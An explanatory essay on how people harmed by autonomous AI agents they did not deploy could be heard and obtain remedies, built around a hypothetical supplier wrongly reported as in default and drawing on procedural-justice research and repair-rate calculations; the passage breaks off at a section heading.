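# Giving affected third parties a voice in the oversight of autonomous AI agents

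## Who is affected by an AI agent without having deployed it

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that takes actions, such as sending messages or changing records, with little step-by-step supervision. Businesses use agents to answer customers, change bookings, write software and update files. An agent works for the people who deploy and instruct it, but its actions can also affect people who did neither. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) mention a colleague whose work an agent alters and a passenger whose trip it cancels. How such people could object, and whether being heard would help them, are questions of AI governance, though much of the relevant research predates AI agents.

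Scholars define "AI agent" differently. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) contrasts language models, "copilots" that produce content on request, with agents, "autopilots" that plan and carry out whole tasks. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes a loop in which the system takes in information about its surroundings, acts on them in pursuit of an objective, and takes in the changed surroundings before acting again. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of thirty widely used products, applied a stricter test, under which a system had to work with minimal oversight, pursue a broad goal through several steps, change its environment rather than only converse, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks.

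An agent's power to change its environment matters most to outsiders. A chatbot's mistake usually harms someone only after a person has acted on it, whereas an agent can alter a record before anyone has read its output. In six of the thirty products, all built for businesses, an event such as a new email can start the agent, which then works without human involvement.

### A supplier wrongly reported as in default

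Suppose a construction company runs an agent that checks the finances of every firm in its supply chain. One small supplier, a joinery workshop with eight employees, sells window frames to a subcontractor and has never dealt with the construction company. A court publishes a notice that a different firm, with almost the same name, has defaulted on a loan. The agent matches the notice to the workshop, writes "in default" in the company's file and emails a warning to four partner firms. By the end of the week, one of them has cancelled an order for frames and another, a timber merchant, has stopped selling to the workshop on credit, and the workshop's owner does not know why.

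A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions an agent should follow. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and can change or stop it. An affected third party, or non-principal, is someone who is affected by an agent's action but neither deployed nor instructed the agent. Here the construction company is the operator, and both the company and the purchasing clerk who told the agent to watch for defaults are principals. The supplier is an affected third party. The four partner firms are, strictly, affected third parties too, but their position is odd because the warning misled them and two of their own decisions cost the supplier money.

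AI developers build a similar division into their models. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, lists the principals as Anthropic, operators, and users (the people who converse with the model). Claude should give weight to other people's interests without acting on their behalf. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side but not represent it. It should treat any instructions in an incoming email as information, not commands.

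OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, ranks instructions in a "chain of command". In the February 2025 version, as Riedl and Desai describe it, the deploying platform's instructions come first, then the developer's, then the user's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the October 2026 revision. However, OpenAI now lets users override one principle that previously only the Spec itself could set, on controlling and communicating an agent's side effects. This may make little practical difference, since users already had much of this latitude, but side effects are what third parties experience.

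If an agent obeyed every message it received, a stranger could take it over by email, which is a good reason to deny outsiders the power to command it. Staufer and colleagues record such attacks, known as prompt injection, against browser agents. But the same rule applies when the supplier writes to tell the agent that it has the wrong company and should withdraw the warning. The agent may weigh the message, but whether it makes the correction depends on its principals' guidance and the model's judgment, and the supplier cannot dictate either.

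Kolt raises a problem that would remain even if agents made no mistakes of identity. Much work on AI safety has aimed to build an agent that reliably pursues one person's goals, but such an agent can succeed completely while harming everyone else. Because the construction company loses money when it misses a real default, while the supplier loses money when the company reports a false one, an agent that served only the company would send out warnings on fairly weak evidence. From the company's point of view, it would be working well.

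### What a user has and the supplier lacks

An unhappy user can usually start from a contract with whoever provides the agent. The supplier has no contract with the construction company or with the firm that sold the company its software. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure for AI systems, a harmed outsider whom no contract covers has a remedy, "if at all", in the common law, which judges have built up case by case. The supplier would have to sue, perhaps for negligence, over an order that it needed that month. The law is also unsettled where several agents are involved. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on law and technology, has left open how contracts that divide the risk in advance interact with liability in negligence and agency.

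Agency law, the law of people who act on behalf of others, only partly fits the supplier's case. Riedl and Desai point out that it has always counted three parties (principal, agent and third party), where computer science has counted two. It encourages an agent to disclose its principal, so that a seller can judge whether the principal will pay. But the third party in those rules is mostly someone who does business through the agent, while the supplier is a bystander whom the agent described to others. A principal can also be liable when an agent wrongs a bystander, but *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on liability for AI agents, notes that the principal may be abroad, hard to trace or unable to pay. The supplier is better placed than some bystanders because none of these problems applies to the construction company.

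The purchasing clerk can also open the agent's control panel, correct an instruction and, in many products, stop the agent. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop twenty of the thirty agents. The supplier can't do any of this because it has no account.

The supplier may not even know that there is an agent. For twenty-one of the thirty products, the same catalogue records no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with AI. Some of these products may do so anyway, but sellers of business platforms generally leave disclosure to the customer, so here the construction company decides whether anyone is told. A notice that the email came from an AI agent would go to the partner firms that received it, so the supplier needs a different notice, telling it that a warning exists.

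Without the agent's records, the owner also cannot see the court notice, and so cannot guess that the problem involves a name. But giving the owner the complete log would expose the finances of every other firm the agent checked. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that an affected third party may need only four things: the action that involved it, the authority claimed for that action, the organisation responsible, and a way to get errors corrected.

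Finally, a dissatisfied user can leave. The construction company can cancel its subscription and buy another agent, which gives the software firm a reason to listen. The supplier cannot stop being the subject of somebody else's emails unless it leaves the trade, so the operator loses nothing if the supplier is unhappy. Current agent systems also seldom document any recourse for third parties like the supplier.

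### Being heard, having influence, getting a remedy

Say that the owner does find out, because a friendly customer forwards the warning, and telephones the construction company.

Voice is the opportunity to state one's views or evidence to whoever decides. The owner has voice if the call reaches a credit manager who hears the explanation about the two names and can withdraw the warning. A call centre that logs the complaint without passing it on does not give the owner voice.

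Process control is influence over what information and arguments the decision-maker considers. The owner has some if the manager must compare the two firms' registration numbers on request, or read the bank's letter before ruling. The owner can have a voice without much process control. For example, the manager may listen to the owner for ten minutes and then decide from the agent's summary alone.

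Decision control is influence over the decision itself, such as a vote or a veto. The supplier would have it if no warning could go out without its consent, or if it had a seat on a panel that ruled on disputed warnings. A veto would make the warnings worthless, because a firm that really had defaulted would use it too. Decision control is easier to defend when a decision depends on what the affected people want than when it depends, as here, on a fact about one of them.

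A contestation channel lets an affected person challenge an action, have it reviewed and obtain a remedy. Shi and DiFranzo apply a similar test to published descriptions of agents, and a feedback form with no documented review behind it does not fully meet their test. For the supplier, a working channel would need an address that an outsider can find, a number that identifies the warning, and a reviewer who can see the court notice. The reviewer would also need the power to write to the four partner firms, because correcting the company's own file would not correct the emails already sent to them.

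An operator can also correct errors without hearing from the people affected. If the company checked registration numbers every night and withdrew every mismatched warning, the supplier might get its credit back before learning of the problem. Such a check is not a contestation channel, since nobody challenges anything, but it is a serious alternative use of the same money. The argument for a channel is strongest where the affected person knows something that the operator's own checks would miss.

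### Satisfaction and repair

Perceived fairness is how fair people judge a procedure or its result to be, whatever its actual quality. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an authority is entitled to make decisions and should be accepted. Outcome improvement is a measurable change in what happens, such as fewer wrongful actions or more of those actions being repaired.

People often treat these as the same thing, but the supplier's case shows that they can differ. The owner might find the credit manager patient and even-handed, and still think that a construction company should not circulate warnings about firms it does not trade with. Or the owner might accept that the trade needs such warnings and be furious about how this one was handled. An interview would reveal either attitude, but finding out whether the timber merchant had restored the credit would require checking the merchant's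 accounts.

For a contestation channel the most direct measure of outcome improvement is the repair rate, the share of wrongful actions that the channel ends up correcting in time. Imagine that the agent sends out 100 false warnings in a year, each about a different firm. Twenty of the firms find out and ten of those complain. The reviewer upholds eight complaints, and six corrections arrive before the firm has lost an order. The repair rate is then

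20/100 × 10/20 × 8/10 × 6/8 = 6/100, or 6 per cent.

The company could truthfully announce that it upheld 80 per cent of complaints. A survey of complainants might look good too, because it would leave out the eighty firms that never heard of their warnings. Even if the reviewer upheld all ten complaints on the day they arrived, the repair rate would be only 10 per cent. In this example, notifying more firms would raise the repair rate far more than improving how complaints are reviewed.

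A company could score well on the repair rate by withdrawing every disputed warning, including the true ones, so a fair assessment also has to count mistaken corrections.

Placebo participation means offering people a voice that makes them more satisfied or accepting but has no effect on decisions. The construction company would be practising it if the credit manager listened politely to every complaint and the owners left calmer, but every warning stood regardless of what they said.

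### Two questions, and evidence from elsewhere

When does being heard change what happens, and not only how fair it feels? And how can anyone recognise participation that changes nothing?

A single case rarely shows whether the decision would have been different if the affected people had said something else, or nothing. A manager who rejects a complaint after comparing the registration numbers has based the decision on evidence, and would have accepted a complaint with better evidence. A manager who withdraws a warning after a complaint may have been about to do so anyway. The supplier sees only one complaint and one reply, so it has almost no way to tell. Someone who can compare many complaints, or arrange for only some people to have a say, is much better placed to find out.

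Few such comparisons exist for AI agents because the products are new. Staufer and colleagues found that twenty-four of the thirty they studied either came out or received major new agent features in 2024 or 2025. A channel also has to operate for a while before anyone can count what it corrects. Most of the evidence comes from courts, workplaces, villages, regulators and online platforms, which have used hearings, complaints, votes and appeals for longer.

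How well this evidence applies to AI agents depends on the setting. A litigant receives a summons and faces a named judge. An employee has a contract, knows the manager and can resign. Villagers who choose between a well and a road are expressing preferences, whereas the supplier is disputing a fact. Regulators that handle complaints about companies are a closer match, particularly if they can order a remedy, but the complainant is often the company's customer. Online platforms resemble AI agents in the number of automated decisions they make, but someone who appeals the removal of a post has an account and can usually see that the post is gone. Nearly all of these people know that someone has made a decision about them. The findings therefore apply mainly to what happens after the supplier's friendly customer has forwarded the email, and much less to the weeks before.

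## Theories of why being heard matters and when it should change results

In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker argued that people want to be heard because a hearing gives them some influence over the result. In 1988, the psychologists E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler added that people also take a hearing as a sign of their standing in a group. If people want only influence, the supplier's owner should feel cheated on learning that the call with the credit manager could not have changed anything. If standing matters too, a courteous call might still satisfy the owner, at least if the owner cares about the group that the manager represents. These theories cannot establish how often either happens, but they can suggest which disputes a hearing should help settle correctly and who is likely to be satisfied by a hearing that cannot change the result.

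### Control over the evidence and control over the decision

In early experiments described in their 1975 book, Thibaut and Walker found that disputants thought a procedure fairer when it let them argue their case, even if they lost. They attributed this to process control, meaning influence over the evidence. They reasoned that people valued this control because they expected it to bring them the result they wanted.

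Three years later, in an article called *A Theory of Procedure*, they asked which procedure suits which dispute. Americans were then debating proposals for a "science court" that would keep politics out of technical questions, and Thibaut and Walker argued that scientific questions and lawsuits needed different forums. According to Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, their reasoning starts from what the parties stand to gain. In a cognitive conflict, the correct answer benefits everyone involved and a wrong one harms everyone. For example, two engineers may disagree about how much weight a beam will bear, but neither gains if it breaks. In a conflict of interest, such as two heirs dividing an estate, giving one party more means giving another less, and the parties will not agree that any one solution is correct.

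For cognitive conflicts, Thibaut and Walker recommended an inquisitorial procedure, in which a neutral official gathers the evidence and decides, so the parties have neither process control nor decision control. A single investigator with one search plan is more likely to find the relevant facts, and wastes less effort, than two parties who each want to win. For conflicts of interest, they recommended an adversarial procedure, in which the parties collect and present their own evidence and a judge or jury decides. The parties then have a good deal of process control but no decision control. They can describe their circumstances with "full particularities and contexts", and although their accounts may be slanted, the main aim is a fair division. For the rare disputes that mix the two kinds of conflict, Thibaut and Walker proposed two stages, one to establish the facts and another to argue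 about the division.

The supplier's dispute looks at first like a cognitive conflict, because the question is which of two firms defaulted and the construction company has little to gain from a wrong answer. People also go on relying on the finding, a feature Thibaut and Walker associated with science. The agent and the partner firms may act on the entry "in default" again next month, whereas a court's view of the facts usually stops mattering once the court has divided up the money.

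But a firm that really had defaulted would also want its warning withdrawn, so the reviewer cannot assume that every complainant wants the truth. The two sides also have opposed interests over how much evidence the company should need before it sends a warning, and over who pays for the cancelled order. Under the two-stage proposal, a neutral reviewer would first compare the registration numbers. A separate procedure, in which suppliers could argue their side, would then settle the standard of evidence and any compensation. Thibaut and Walker did not consider such a case, and they had in mind a disinterested official, not a credit manager employed by the construction company.

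They counted nearly all lawsuits as conflicts of interest, even a trial over who committed a crime, because the prosecutor and the defendant want incompatible results. Sevier objects that such a trial depends on the same kind of question as a scientific inquiry. In Sevier's experiments, members of the public saw these trials as mainly about truth, and saw cases that required comparing people, such as whether someone had behaved reasonably, as mainly about justice. Participants were also more willing to regard a tribunal as legitimate when its procedure suited the dispute. This is evidence about perceived legitimacy, and the better-matched procedure may not have produced more correct decisions.

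Older experiments that Sevier reviews did look at the quality of the evidence and the decisions, and their results don't clearly favour either adversarial or inquisitorial procedure. In one, Lind, Thibaut and Walker asked people to gather facts either as one side's advocate or as a neutral investigator. Both searched about equally hard, but the advocates passed on almost none of the facts that hurt their client, while the investigators reported helpful and unhelpful facts in nearly the same proportion. In another, decision-makers first learned how similar cases had turned out, and this influenced their judgment under an inquisitorial procedure but not under an adversarial one. A credit manager who has just confirmed forty genuine defaults could be influenced in the same way when the joinery workshop calls. This risk is a reason to let the workshop's owner present evidence even where a neutral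 reviewer should lead the inquiry.

Thibaut and Walker's explanation also implies that people who get a say should expect to do better. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) tested this with 129 students in a creativity contest. The experimenters said that the more creative half would each win $5, and let only some students explain why their ideas deserved to win. Those students were more confident of winning, although the number of prizes was the same however many students spoke, and the experimenters in fact announced winners at random. Across two studies, this extra confidence explained only part of the effect of voice on perceived fairness. So complainants' optimism is poor evidence that a complaints channel works, and people evidently value being heard for some other reason as well.

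### A hearing as a sign of standing

Lind and Tyler's group-value theory offers a reason why being heard matters even to people who then lose. According to Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997), in *Procedural Context and Culture*, people see a procedure as fair when it conveys that they are full members of the group behind it, and unfair when it suggests exclusion or second-class status. They judge this by whether the authority seems willing to consider their needs, treats them with the respect due to a member, and decides on a full and open assessment of the facts. Being asked for their views is a favorable sign on all three criteria.

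Lind and colleagues asked 729 students in the United States, Germany and Hong Kong to recall a real dispute, and then asked American and Japanese students to rate ways of resolving an imaginary one. In both studies, judgments about needs, respect and neutrality appeared to account for the link between having a voice and thinking the procedure fair. These results are correlations among students' ratings, so they fit the theory but don't show that voice works this way. They also don't rule out that people value voice because they hope to win, since a person can want both to win and to matter. Hildreth and colleagues found that psychologists still disagree about how much weight each motive carries, despite attempts to separate them, such as a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley.

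Group-value theory explains how placebo participation could succeed. Huo (2003) describes fair treatment and shared identity as ways authorities can get people to accept a decision voluntarily, whatever its outcome, and calls them "a powerful tool". This acceptance is useful to everybody when the decision is sound, but it leaves the error uncorrected if, for example, the agent has the wrong company.

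### People who share no group with the operator

Employees and citizens belong to the bodies that make decisions about them, but the supplier does not belong to the construction company. Lind and Tyler did not write about bystanders to an AI agent, so any prediction about the supplier is an inference from their theory. If respectful treatment matters because people learn from it where they stand in a group, they should learn little from treatment by an organisation to which they feel no attachment, and should judge it mainly by what they got. The owner would care less than an employee would about the manager's patience and more about whether the warning was withdrawn, and a polite hearing that changed nothing would be less likely to placate the owner.

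Huo, Smith and colleagues (1996), in *Superordinate Identification, Subgroup Identification, and Justice Concerns*, surveyed members of ethnically based unions at a public-sector organisation about conflicts with their supervisors, and analysed the 221 whose supervisor came from a different ethnic group. Among those who identified strongly with both the organisation and their own ethnic group, good treatment predicted acceptance of the supervisor's decision about twice as strongly as a favourable outcome did (standardised coefficients of 0.55 and 0.27). Among those who identified strongly with their ethnic group but weakly with the organisation, a favourable outcome was the stronger predictor (0.71, compared with 0.11 for treatment).

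Only 29 per cent of recipients answered the survey, and because it was taken at one time, it cannot show that weak identification caused the difference. Even the most detached of these employees worked for the organisation. Huo and colleagues left out employees who identified weakly with both groups, because group-value theory makes no prediction about people who attach little value to group memberships.

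In *The Self-Relevant Implications of the Group-Value Model*, Smith, Tyler and colleagues (1998) tested how people respond to an authority from outside their own group. Students at the University of California, Berkeley took a test, which a graduate student marked either carefully and courteously or after a glance at the first page. Some students believed the marker was from Berkeley, and others believed she was from Stanford, a rival university. Good treatment by the Berkeley marker raised students' sense that others respected them from 4.64 to 5.36 on a seven-point scale, while good treatment by the Stanford marker made no reliable difference. In a second experiment, students with poor results reported feeling more respected after rude messages from a Stanford supervisor than after polite ones, perhaps because they could dismiss an outsider's rudeness as illegitimate.

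The same experiment with the markers gives a reason to doubt that an empty hearing has no effect on outsiders. Students rated the Stanford marker's conduct at 5.03 when she was courteous and 3.80 when she was not. An operator might therefore fail to make the supplier feel respected and still do well in a satisfaction survey. Berkeley and Stanford students also have a lot in common, and a joiner and a construction company do too, to a lesser extent. An owner who thinks of both firms as part of the local building trade may react more like a member of the same group than the inference suggests.

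A hearing could also have less effect on outsiders who depend on the operator. Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and Wilke (2007), in *Procedural justice in authority relations*, found that voice made less difference to people's judgments of a procedure when they depended strongly on the authority. They attribute this to such people's suspicion that the authority isn't considering their views. A supplier whose credit depends on one company's warning might well suspect this. Unequal treatment may provoke a stronger reaction. In an experiment by Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and colleagues (2006), in *How do people react to negative procedures?*, participants responded most negatively when they had no say, another participant did, and they had reason to suspect bias because of the groups involved. An operator that answers its customers and ignores bystanders could cause the same resentment if the bystanders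 find out.

### Information, pressure and cooperation

A hearing improves results only if someone acts differently because of it. The decision-maker may learn something new, come under pressure, or get more cooperation from the people heard.

The workshop's owner knows its registration number and can produce a letter from its bank, and the agent may not have looked at either. This information can change the result only if the manager receives it in time, can check it and has the authority to withdraw the warning. To change the result, the owner needs process control, but not decision control. Citizens also seem to value hearings as a chance to correct errors. *What Is Procedural Justice?* reports that this is one of the criteria by which they judge legal procedures, though what people mean by a fair procedure varies with the situation.

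Pressure can work even when the manager learns nothing. A fine, a lawsuit or a newspaper story can make it expensive to ignore complaints, and the risk of one may make the company check more carefully before it sends the next warning. The supplier cannot exert much pressure alone, so a regulator or an important customer would have to take up the case. Pressure also helps people who are in the wrong. A large firm that really has defaulted might get its warning withdrawn by threatening to sue, while the workshop might get only a form letter in reply to its complaint.

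Being heard may make people more willing to cooperate, even if the decision stays the same. Lind and colleagues cite research that connects perceived procedural fairness with obeying laws and keeping to mediated agreements. Where a result depends on many people's efforts, as when villagers have to maintain a well, this cooperation could matter more than a change of plan. A wronged supplier has less to contribute. It might keep sending the company its accounts, which would help the agent avoid later mistakes, but it would mostly cooperate by not making a fuss.

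Villagers who are consulted about a well may maintain it better even if they had no effect on which well was chosen. Finding out whether participation changed anything therefore requires examining what people did afterwards as well as what the authority decided.

In principle, we can also tell these explanations apart by their effects. If being heard matters because it supplies information, well-supported complaints should succeed more often than weak ones, whoever makes them. If larger complainants or more publicized complaints succeed more often on the same evidence, pressure is the more likely cause. If being heard increases cooperation, the effect should appear in behaviour after the decision. When people are pleased with the hearing but none of these effects appear, it has changed only how they feel.

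### The repair rate as a product of shares

A channel can fail before anybody has been heard. The repair rate is the product of five shares, each of which applies only to the cases that survived the previous step:

repair rate = notified × able to identify the operator × files × upheld × remedied in time

The upheld share here means the share of valid complaints that the reviewer accepts. Because the shares are conditional, an operator cannot combine averages from different populations in the formula. If the firms that receive notice are mostly large ones with lawyers, the filing share has to be measured among those firms, not among suppliers in general.

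Suppose that AI agents carry out 10,000 wrongful actions, each affecting one person, and that the shares are 0.4, 0.5, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8. These numbers and those in the calculations below are invented. The repair rate is then 0.0192, or just under 2 per cent. The table compares this channel with two others. One has a better reviewer, who upholds 0.9 of valid complaints. The other keeps the original reviewer but notifies everyone and names the operator in the notice.

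| Cases remaining after each step | Original channel | Better reviewer | Full notice, operator named |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrongful actions | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Affected person notified | 4,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Able to identify the operator | 2,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Files a complaint | 400 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Complaint upheld | 240 | 360 | 1,200 |
| Remedied in time | 192 | 288 | 960 |

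The better reviewer adds 96 repairs and full notice adds 768. The formula multiplies the shares together, so raising any one of them by half raises the repair rate by half, but some have more room to rise. The share remedied in time is already 0.8 and can grow by at most a quarter, while the share that files could in principle grow fivefold.

The figure of 960 assumes that newly notified people file at the same rate as those who already knew, which they may not. People who already know about a wrongful action often know because it hurt them, as when the timber merchant stopped the workshop's credit. Someone who learns of it from a notice may have suffered less and have less reason to file. Still, the filing rate would have to drop from 20 per cent to 6 per cent before full notice did no better than the better reviewer. Delay could also cancel the gain, since the reviewer would face 2,000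 valid complaints instead of 400. With filing at 20 per cent, full notice would lose its advantage if only 24 per cent of remedies arrived in time.

An outsider's lack of attachment might also affect whether they file. Platow, Huo and colleagues (2015), in *Social Identification Predicts Desires and Expectations for Voice*, asked 186 Australian students with jobs how strongly they identified with their workplace and how much say they wanted and expected there. Students who identified more strongly tended to want and expect more say, with a moderate correlation of 0.43. Outsiders may therefore not expect an operator to listen, and so may not write, although the supplier who lost an order has a motive to write that the students may not have had.

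Few disputes reach a formal procedure. Barendrecht (2026), in *Alternative Dispute Resolution*, estimates that about 1.6 per cent of justice problems worldwide end in formal mediation or arbitration, and reports that negotiated agreement is far more common. If the owner got the warning withdrawn by phoning the right person, the channel's records might well not show it.

### Complaints about actions that were correct

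The repair rate covers only wrongful actions, but people complain about correct ones too. A firm that has defaulted may hope to win with a complaint it knows is unjustified, or it may honestly dispute the debt.

Suppose agents take 100,000 actions, of which 2 per cent are wrongful. Of the 2,000 people wronged, 20 per cent complain, as do 1 per cent of the people affected by the other 98,000 actions. The 20 per cent is now a share of everyone wronged, including those who never find out, and the equivalent figure for the original channel above was 4 per cent. A reviewer then correctly decides 90 per cent of the valid complaints and 90 per cent of the mistaken ones.

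| | Valid complaints | Mistaken complaints | All complaints |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Received | 400 | 980 | 1,380 |
| Upheld | 360 | 98 | 458 |
| Rejected | 40 | 882 | 922 |

A wronged person is twenty times as likely to complain as anyone else, but only 29 per cent of complaints are valid because correct actions far outnumber wrongful ones. The reviewer upholds 458 complaints, and 98 of those decisions reverse a correct action. If the operator gave way to every complaint without review, it would correct all 400 wrongful actions but also undo 980 correct ones. Review prevents 882 of those mistakes but rejects 40 valid complaints. Whether review is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For example, a false warning could ruin a small workshop, while withdrawing a true one could leave four partner firms with a bad debt.

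The reviewer in this example accepts nine in ten valid complaints, but the operator upholds only 33 per cent of all complaints, which a journalist might take as evidence of stonewalling. To discover the reviewer's acceptance rate for valid complaints, somebody would have to establish independently which complaints were valid, for instance by reinvestigating a random sample that included rejected ones.

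The reviewer is also probably not equally accurate on valid and mistaken complaints. A reviewer who knows that seven complaints in ten are mistaken may lean towards rejection, much as earlier cases swayed the inquisitorial decision-makers in the experiment that Sevier describes. More firms in default may also complain once they learn that complaining is easy and sometimes works. If 5 per cent of people affected by correct actions complained, the same reviewer would uphold 490 mistaken complaints alongside the 360 valid ones. The risk comes from the conflict of interest in the case, because in a pure cognitive conflict nobody would want a correct warning withdrawn.

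Neither calculation counts the other errors that a complaint prevents. If the workshop's call led the company to match firms by registration number, it might prevent thousands of false warnings, but none of these would count as repairs. The repair rate could even fall if the remaining errors were harder for people to notice. An operator could also wrong the same firm every month and still score very well if it corrected the mistake promptly each time.

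The shares are also averages over people who differ in their ability to complain. Suppose the 2,000 people able to file in the original channel were 1,000 large firms, which complain 35 per cent of the time, and 1,000 small ones, which complain 5 per cent of the time. The reviewer would still receive 400 valid complaints and the operator would still repair 192 cases, but 168 of the repairs would go to large firms and 24 to small ones. Sending more notices would not close that gap if the small firms stay silent because they lack the time to write a complaint.

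## Laboratory experiments on being heard before and after a decision

If people want a hearing only for the influence it gives them, a hearing after the decision should be worthless to them. In 1990, Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested this on 179 male students, whose task was to draw up class schedules. An experimenter set the target number of schedules. Some students had no say in the target, some gave their opinion after the experimenter had decided, and some gave it beforehand. The researchers also varied whether students received relevant information about the task, irrelevant information or none, which made nine groups of about twenty. The table gives the averages for the three hearing conditions.

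| | No say | Say after the decision | Say before the decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fairness of the procedure (five-point scale) | 2.43 | 3.15 | 3.70 |
| Perceived control | 1.68 | 2.52 | 3.26 |
| Schedules completed | 4.67 | 5.85 | 6.58 |

Students who spoke too late to change the target still thought the procedure much fairer than students who never spoke. The late hearing accounted for 0.72 points of the full 1.27-point rise in perceived fairness. It was placebo participation with respect to the target, but it also changed how much work students did for the experimenter. The late speakers completed a quarter more schedules than the silent students, as one would expect if being heard makes people more cooperative.

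The late speakers also felt they had more control than the silent students did, although they had none. This makes the experiment harder to interpret, because they may have valued being heard only because they thought it gave them influence. Hildreth and colleagues cite later work by Shapiro and Brett, who found that people asked for their views after a decision often believe they might still affect the result.

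Lind, Kanfer and Earley used a mediation analysis to separate the desire for influence from other reasons for valuing a hearing. They compared the groups' fairness ratings, first among all students and then among students who reported the same amount of control. If the difference had vanished in the second comparison, perceived control could have accounted for all of it. It shrank but did not vanish, and the researchers concluded that people value a hearing both for influence and for other reasons. However, a few questionnaire items measure a feeling of control imprecisely, so adjusting for the answers removes too little of the difference, and the remainder can look like a separate motive. The experimenters also assigned only the hearings, so other things could have affected how much control students reported. A student who liked the experimenter, for example, might have rated both control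 and fairness highly.

The students who spoke before the decision differed from the others in more than timing. The experimenter proposed a target of 12 schedules, listened to them and then lowered the target to 10. Their higher ratings could come from the timing, the visible concession or the easier target, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. It is therefore good evidence that a late hearing is better than none, but much weaker evidence that an early hearing that changes nothing is better than a late one.

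### Raised expectations

Being asked for an opinion may itself lead people to expect a better result, as it did in the creativity contest described earlier. Hildreth and colleagues repeated the contest with 355 people, who listed uses for a cardboard box or a staple. The more creative half would qualify for a chance at one of ten $50 gift certificates. As before, those who could make their case expected to do better than those who could not. The gap was about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary), compared with about 0.65 in the first contest. The effect on perceived fairness was smaller both times, roughly a third of a standard deviation.

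The mediation tests in both studies detected no reliable contribution from optimism to the effect on fairness, although the article's summary attributes part of the effect to it. Feeling valued by the experimenter did help explain why people who were given a say gave higher ratings than people whom the experimenter had openly refused one.

Hildreth and colleagues warn managers who hope to pacify people with a purely symbolic hearing that inviting people to speak makes the process seem fair but also raises their hopes, so the decision disappoints them. The argument is reasonable, but their own data do not show this disappointment. When they asked people how they felt about the experience after announcing the results, having had a say reliably made a difference only among the losers, who felt more positive. Winning or losing accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in people's reactions,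 compared with 2 per cent for having a say.

The ultimatum game provides better evidence that hopes can cause trouble. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the second player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Ong, Riyanto and Sheffrin, in *How does voice matter?* (2012), let some second players state their views first, and found strong effects from both self-expression and raised expectations. According to the summary in Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska's *How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-Makers* (2017), players who addressed the experimenter became willing to accept less, while those who addressed the proposer held out for more.

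The proposer controlled the split, and the experimenter had no part in it. If complainants react similarly, complaining to a call centre that can do nothing might calm the workshop's owner more than complaining to a credit manager who could withdraw the warning but doesn't. The analogy is loose because the players knew who controlled the money, whereas someone phoning a large company may not know whether the person who answers can do anything.

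Misplaced optimism after a hearing can also keep people from seeking another remedy while it might still work. None of these contests could measure this effect, because the contestants had nowhere else to turn. An owner who ends the call expecting a correction, for example, may wait a week before phoning the timber merchant or a lawyer.

### Silence and refusal

An experimenter can withhold a hearing by refusing it or by never mentioning it. The psychologist Kees van den Bos drew attention to this difference in 1999, after many researchers had treated both as "no voice". He found that people who know little about a procedure tend to judge it by whether the result seems fair. In earlier experiments with Riël Vermunt and Henk Wilke, he had found that people judge being refused a say more harshly if they had expected to get one.

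In their second contest, Hildreth and colleagues compared not mentioning a hearing (silence) with mentioning one and withholding it (refusal). They told the refused group that contestants normally explain why their ideas are creative, but that this group would skip that step and write about their hometowns. The other group received only the hometown assignment. Fairness ratings averaged 6.28 on an eight-point scale after silence and 6.09 after refusal, a difference that could easily be chance, but the refused group felt somewhat less valued (5.23 against 5.49). Hildreth and colleagues suggest that people taking part in a study don't mind the absence of a hearing because they don't expect one, and that silence might upset people as much as refusal where they do expect one.

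The workshop's owner starts in the silent condition, because nobody has told the owner about the warning or refused to discuss it. Once the friendly customer forwards the email, the owner will probably judge the company by the lost credit. A company that advertises a complaints address and then ignores the letters moves people into the refused condition. This gives operators a bad incentive to say nothing, since silence may lose them less goodwill than a broken promise and also ensures that hardly anyone complains.

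Complainants who are surveyed may misreport whether they were heard. In the second contest, the researchers asked all participants whether they had been able to make a case for their work. About one in five of those who had received only the hometown assignment, with no mention of a hearing, wrongly said they had, apparently believing it.

### Having the chance to speak, and using it

In Hildreth's studies, contestants who were given a say received a form and filled it in, so everyone who had the chance to speak also spoke. Avery (2000), in *Action or opportunity*, separated the two in an experiment with 100 undergraduates. Having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair the students thought the procedure was, but whether they spoke did not.

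An operator could therefore improve its reputation for fairness with a complaint form that hardly anyone fills in. That may be harmless if few people have anything to complain about. But Avery also found that people spoke up more when they believed it would make a difference and when they were more confident in their ability to do so. A low number of complaints may mean either that an AI agent makes few mistakes or that the people it wrongs think complaining is pointless, and the operator's satisfaction scores would not show which is true.

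*Disentangling the effects of voice* (Avery and Quiñones, 2002), the published follow-up, had 102 undergraduates simulate planning an orientation week. Believing they had a chance to speak raised the students' perceptions of fairness, beyond the effect of the chance they were actually given. This time speaking mattered too, but its effect depended on whether it seemed to influence anything. Perceived fairness was lowest among students who had no official opportunity to speak and perceived little opportunity, but spoke a great deal anyway, to no effect. Avery's earlier study may therefore have found no effect of speaking because it averaged together people who felt better for speaking and people who felt worse.

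The workshop's owner is more like those least satisfied students than the contented ones. Most operators have no channel for outsiders, so an owner who telephones five times is speaking uninvited and, quite possibly, without effect.

### Kindness towards an authority that listened

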